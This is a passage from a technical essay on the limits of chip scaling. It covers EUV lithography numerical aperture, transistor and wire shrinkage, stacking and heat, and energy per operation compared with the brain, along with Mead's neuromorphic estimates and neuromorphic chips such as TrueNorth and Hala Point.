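Wider mirrors also reduce random variation in features that older machines can already print. They collect more of the diffracted light, which makes the boundary between bright and dark sharper, so a random change in dose moves the edge of a line less. When imec raised the NA from 0.33 to 0.55, the variation in the size of holes and pillars at a pitch of 29 nm fell by 18 to 42 percent. Imec also reports an improvement of about 60 percent in the dose needed. A further increase in NA should help in the same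 way, though by less.

The first objection is that the depth of focus would shrink from about 31 nm to 17 nm. The resist would then have to be thinner, and a thinner resist absorbs fewer photons. In March 2026, Chen argued in *Exposing EUV* that the probability of pinholes rises exponentially as the resist gets thinner, and called this "a fundamental problem for increasing EUV NA".

Polarisation is another difficulty, because two beams interfere fully only if their electric fields point the same way. In half of ordinary light, the field lies in the plane containing both beams, so at steep angles the two fields point in different directions. At an NA of 0.55, beams from opposite edges of the mirror cross at 67 degrees, and the stripes have about 70 percent of full contrast. At 0.75, they would cross at 97 degrees, and the contrast would fall to about 44 percent. A filter could remove the half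 of the light that interferes poorly, but EUV machines have no light to spare.

*Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?* recommends a lower NA instead, with a wider pitch and more than one exposure. It proposes a projector with two mirrors rather than the usual six, which would let through about four times as much light because every mirror absorbs some. The design was only a proposal, and it would bring back the extra masks and exposures that High-NA removes. But raising the NA from 0.55 to 0.75 would make lines only 1.36 times finer, less than one classical step, and chipmakers hesitated for years before paying for 0.55. A machine with an even larger NA will probably sell only if it replaces several exposures with one.

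### Where transistors and wires stop shrinking

Printing finer lines would not by itself make transistors much smaller. A transistor needs room along the direction of the current for its gate, the metal contacts to the source and drain, and the insulation between them, and all three have become hard to shrink.

A transistor that is switched off blocks the current with an energy barrier under the gate. If the gate is too short, the voltage on the drain lowers the barrier and current leaks through. Chipmakers have reduced this leakage by giving the gate more control over the silicon, first with fins and now with gates that wrap all the way round. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculate that 80 billion flat transistors that each leak 10 billionths of an ampere would waste 520 watts, as much as a large processor uses in total. With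 a published leakage figure for fin transistors, the loss is about a hundredth of a watt.

But when a gate is only a few nanometres long, electrons tunnel straight through the barrier, and improving the gate's control over the channel does not stop them. Ho and colleagues cite estimates of the smallest possible gate length that range from 3 nm down to 0.5 nm, the size of the repeating unit in a silicon crystal. Commercial gates are still around 15 nm long and have shortened very little in the past decade.

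A contact's resistance rises as its area shrinks. A contact half as wide and half as long has four times the resistance, and in a small transistor this can cancel much of the gain from a shorter gate.

Wires have the same problem along their whole length. Shrinking a wire's width and height by a factor of 1.4 doubles the resistance of each millimetre. Below about 40 nm, electrons in copper also lose speed by bouncing off the sides of the wire, and the lining that keeps copper from spreading into the insulator takes up a growing share of the width. imec tests ruthenium because both effects are weaker in it. A wire's capacitance does not improve either, and has stayed at about 2 picofarads per centimetre in industry roadmaps since 2007. Better insulators could lower it by a factor of four at most, and the best ones tend to be too brittle for factory use.

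According to Ho and colleagues, the distance between neighbouring gates in the 2022 edition of the industry's roadmap falls only from 48 nm at the 3 nm node to 38 nm in 2037. If the other dimension shrinks in proportion, 1.6 times as many transistors will fit in the same area, less than the doubling that one classical step used to bring.

### Building upwards

Chipmakers therefore plan to stack transistors. Most logic circuits pair two kinds of transistor, one that turns on when the gate voltage is high and one that turns on when it is low. Today the two sit side by side. Intel, Samsung and TSMC have all built laboratory versions with one on top of the other, and they hope to sell such chips in the 2030s. Stacking could at best halve the area, and each pair can be stacked only once.

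Moving the power wires to the back of the chip, as Intel has done, makes the chip harder to cool. To reach the transistors from behind, the manufacturer has to grind away almost all the silicon under them. That silicon used to spread heat sideways, so the hottest spots get hotter.

The most ambitious plan is to stack whole layers of circuitry. Memory makers already do this, with more than 300 layers of cells in the newest flash chips, and it works because hardly any of the cells are active at any moment. A processor's transistors are much more active, so stacking them concentrates more heat. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI processor introduced in 2022, gives off up to 700 watts from 8.1 square centimetres, or 86 watts per square centimetre. A stack of two would have to release 172 watts through each square centimetre of the same cooling surface, and a stack of ten would have to release 860.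 In 1981 two Stanford engineers, David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease, removed 790 watts per square centimetre by pumping water through tiny channels cut in the silicon, but the chip still became 71 °C hotter than the water. Channels between the layers would raise the limit, but they take up room that the vertical connections need.

A brain uses 20 watts across more than a litre of tissue, so each cubic centimetre gives off about 0.015 watts of heat. The silicon of an H100 gives off about 70,000 times as much per cubic centimetre. How tall a chip can be built therefore depends largely on how much energy each operation uses, and a solid block would be possible only if that energy were far lower.

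### Operations per joule

The table compares a 20-watt brain with the Blackwell Ultra, an AI processor that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Nvidia gives its peak speed as 15 × 10^15 operations per second on 4-bit numbers and 5 × 10^15 on 8-bit numbers, at up to 1,400 watts. That comes to 1.1 × 10^13 4-bit operations or 3.6 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule.

| Estimate for the brain, in ops | Brain, per joule | Against 4-bit operations | Against 8-bit operations |
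|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 5 × 10^12 | chip 2 times better | brain 1.4 times better |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | brain 5 times better | brain 14 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | brain 470 times better | brain 1,400 times better |

By Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, silicon has roughly caught up with the brain in energy as well as speed, but by Bostrom's higher estimate, the same chip is still hundreds of times behind.

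Peak figures overstate a chip's efficiency because they leave out most of the energy needed to move data. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, according to Ho and colleagues. If a synapse's strength is stored in one byte, reading it takes 4 × 10^-11 joules, so 20 watts allows 5 × 10^11 reads per second. Carlsmith estimates that a brain's synapses handle 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second, so a 20-watt machine that read a stored strength for each signal would fall short by a factor of 20 to 2,000, even before using any energy for arithmetic.

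LineShine's brain simulation shows the same thing in practice. If the processors running it drew a proportional share of the machine's 42 megawatts, the simulation performed about 7 × 10^8 operations per joule, about 15,000 times fewer than the Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit peak. Part of that gap comes from LineShine's use of numbers longer than 4 bits.

### Carver Mead's factor of ten million

Carver Mead, a Caltech engineer who helped create modern chip design, compared the energy use of microprocessors and the brain in *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990). He estimated that the brain has 10^15 synapses that each receive about ten pulses per second, or 10^16 operations per second in total. Since the brain runs on a few watts, each operation uses about 10^-16 joules. A microprocessor of 1990 used about 10^-7 joules per operation, a billion times as much. Mead expected the best digital technology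 he could imagine to reach 10^-9 joules, still ten million times as much as the brain uses.

Mead thought the transistor was a perfectly good device, but that designers wasted its efficiency in two ways. Most of the charge in a circuit went into the wires instead of the gates, which increased energy use by a factor of about 100, and a digital chip switched about 10,000 transistors to do one operation. He wanted to build analog circuits in which the physics of a single transistor does the calculation, much as he thought nerve cells do.

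The Blackwell Ultra uses about 9 × 10^-14 joules for a 4-bit operation, 10,000 times less than the best chip Mead could imagine. Mead was roughly right about the waste in digital design, which he put at 10,000 transistor switches per operation. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle. Typically about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in a cycle, which makes roughly 15,000 switches per operation. But Mead overestimated the energy used by a small transistor and its short wires by a factor of about 2,000. He allowed 10^-13 joules for each switched transistor and its wiring, and the H100 needs only about 5 × 10^-17.

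His figure for the brain was too favourable as well. If each synapse receives one signal per second instead of ten, and the brain uses 20 watts instead of a few, each of its operations uses 2 × 10^-14 joules. The Blackwell Ultra's arithmetic then uses five times as much energy per operation as the brain. Including the energy needed to fetch a byte from a separate memory chip for every operation raises that factor to about 2,000, so his complaint about wires has held up much better than his factor of ten million.

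### How much efficiency silicon has left

Ho and colleagues tried to calculate the best energy efficiency that chips of the present kind can reach. They considered CMOS, the standard technology with its paired transistors, and 4-bit operations, which favour the chip. In their model, one operation costs

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy needed to switch N transistors at Q joules each. The second is the energy needed to charge N wires, each with length L and capacitance C per metre, to voltage V. They left out leakage because their estimates suggested it would be small. For every quantity, they chose a range of values that a fully optimised chip might reach.

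| Quantity | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Q, energy per switch | 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | Thermal minimum, plus a margin for reliability |
| N, switches or wires per operation | 30 to 3,000 | A 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors |
| C, wire capacitance | 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | From ten times better than today to no change |
| L, wire length | 12.5 to 190 nm | Five times the distance between gates |
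| V, voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | Today's chips use about 0.7 V |

The thermal minimum energy per bit is Landauer's limit, which *Physical Limits of Computing* gives as 9.57 × 10^-24 joules for each kelvin of temperature, or 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. (Ho and colleagues give 4 × 10^-21 because they omit a factor of ln 2, but their range for Q is so wide that the difference hardly matters.) A switch needs 10 to 100 times the minimum to keep random heat from flipping it too often.

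Voltage matters most because the energy used in switching depends on its square. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but its on current would then be only about four times its off current, too small a difference for a complex circuit to work reliably. Some studies find the best efficiency at around 0.2 volts, below which leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Other researchers think 0.5 volts is the practical minimum.

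If we set each quantity to the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors and the wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation, which gives roughly 10^16 operations per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew random values for these quantities thousands of times and got an average of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. Their average is lower because the larger of the two energies dominates the total in most draws. The standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction.

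They compare this limit with the H100, which performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. They assume that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so the limit corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's efficiency. If efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, as it has recently, chips would reach the limit around 2043, about 21 years after the H100's release.

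The factor of 207 depends on the squaring rule, which real chips don't follow. The Blackwell Ultra is only about six times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, where the rule predicts 16. Measured directly at 4 bits, it has a factor of about 440 left. However, the model includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and treats them as typical, so a program that keeps fetching data from memory would hit its limit much earlier. The ranges are also the three researchers' judgements, so the spread of their result reflects their uncertainty and isn't based on an experiment.

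At 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, a 20-watt chip would perform 9.4 × 10^16 4-bit operations per second, about the same as Bostrom's high estimate for the brain. If a lower estimate is right, ordinary silicon could end up well ahead of the brain, at least in arithmetic.

A cheap machine doesn't need that kind of efficiency yet. An H100 sold for about $30,000 in 2023, and five years of electricity for it costs about $3,000 at American industrial prices. Energy would determine the price of computing only if hardware became about ten times cheaper without using less power.

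### Is the brain close to the physical limit?

The programmer Jacob Cannell argued in a 2022 essay, *Brain Efficiency*, that the brain is already near the best efficiency that physics allows for what it does. Yudkowsky had claimed that it was about six orders of magnitude away. If the brain performs 10^15 operations per second, each one uses roughly ten million times Landauer's minimum energy, which is broadly in line with Yudkowsky's claim.

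Cannell replied that a synapse shouldn't be compared with Landauer's minimum, which is the energy needed to erase one bit slowly and with a high risk of error. A synapse multiplies a signal by a strength that can take many values, and any device that does this reliably at body temperature needs far more energy than a single switch. He also stressed that brains and chips both spend most of their energy sending signals. He treated a wire as a chain of tiny steps that must each dissipate some energy to keep the bit intact, and concluded that the brain's wiring uses close to the minimum energy this model allows.

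In a 2023 post, the writer DaemonicSigil disputed the claim that wires have a fixed minimum energy loss per nanometre, because Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information but not for moving it. The physicist Steven Byrnes argued the same year that wire losses could be reduced in practice. A wire's loss depends on its capacitance and voltage, and chips use a high voltage because their transistors need it, so a switch that worked at a lower voltage would reduce losses in the wires too.

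Merkle's figures for the brain allow a rough comparison with chips. A nerve impulse uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules to travel a millimetre, at 0.11 volts. A millimetre of chip wire has a capacitance of 0.2 picofarads, so charging it to 0.7 volts stores 5 × 10^-14 joules, ten times as much. Charged to only 0.11 volts, it would store 1.2 × 10^-15 joules, a quarter of what the nerve uses. The brain therefore uses less energy to send signals than a present-day chip, as Cannell says, but the difference is due to the chip's higher voltage. A metal wire could use less energy than a nerve fibre if there were switches that worked at the nerve's voltage.

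Cannell's claim is strongest if it means that no conventional chip at room temperature will beat the brain by many orders of magnitude. Even so, the limit Ho and colleagues calculated is about 100 times better than a brain that does 10^15 ops. The claim can hold against that figure only if a synaptic operation is worth far more than a 4-bit one, or if practical chips never get near the limit. Both are possible. Neither side has shown that the brain is near an absolute limit, because in principle a machine could recover much of the energy stored in its circuits instead of turning it into heat. Such reversible circuits exist only as small laboratory demonstrations.

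### Chips modelled on the brain

Mead's idea led to chips, most of them digital, that keep their memory next to the circuits that use it. Many of these chips do nothing until a spike arrives.

IBM's TrueNorth chip, from 2014, has a million simulated neurons and 256 million synapses. It analysed video on about 65 milliwatts and used around 26 × 10^-12 joules per synaptic signal. Intel measured nearly the same energy per signal on its first Loihi chip in 2018. A brain that handles 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second on 20 watts uses between 2 × 10^-12 and 2 × 10^-14 joules for each, so these chips used 13 to 1,300 times as much. Their energy per signal was still comparable to that of reading a single byte from ordinary memory.

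IBM's later NorthPole chip keeps memory close to the computing circuits but does not use spikes. In a 2023 image-recognition test, it processed 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia processor of the same 12 nm generation. That is a larger gain than several recent process steps combined, but the chip holds only about 200 megabytes, so a bigger network has to be spread over many chips.

The largest system of this kind is Intel's Hala Point, from 2024. It has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and draws at most 2,600 watts. Reaching 10^14 synapses would take about 780 copies, which would draw 2 megawatts, 100,000 times as much as a brain. Intel says the machine can run its full network up to 20 times faster than a brain. At that speed, the copies would use about 5,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same amount of activity.
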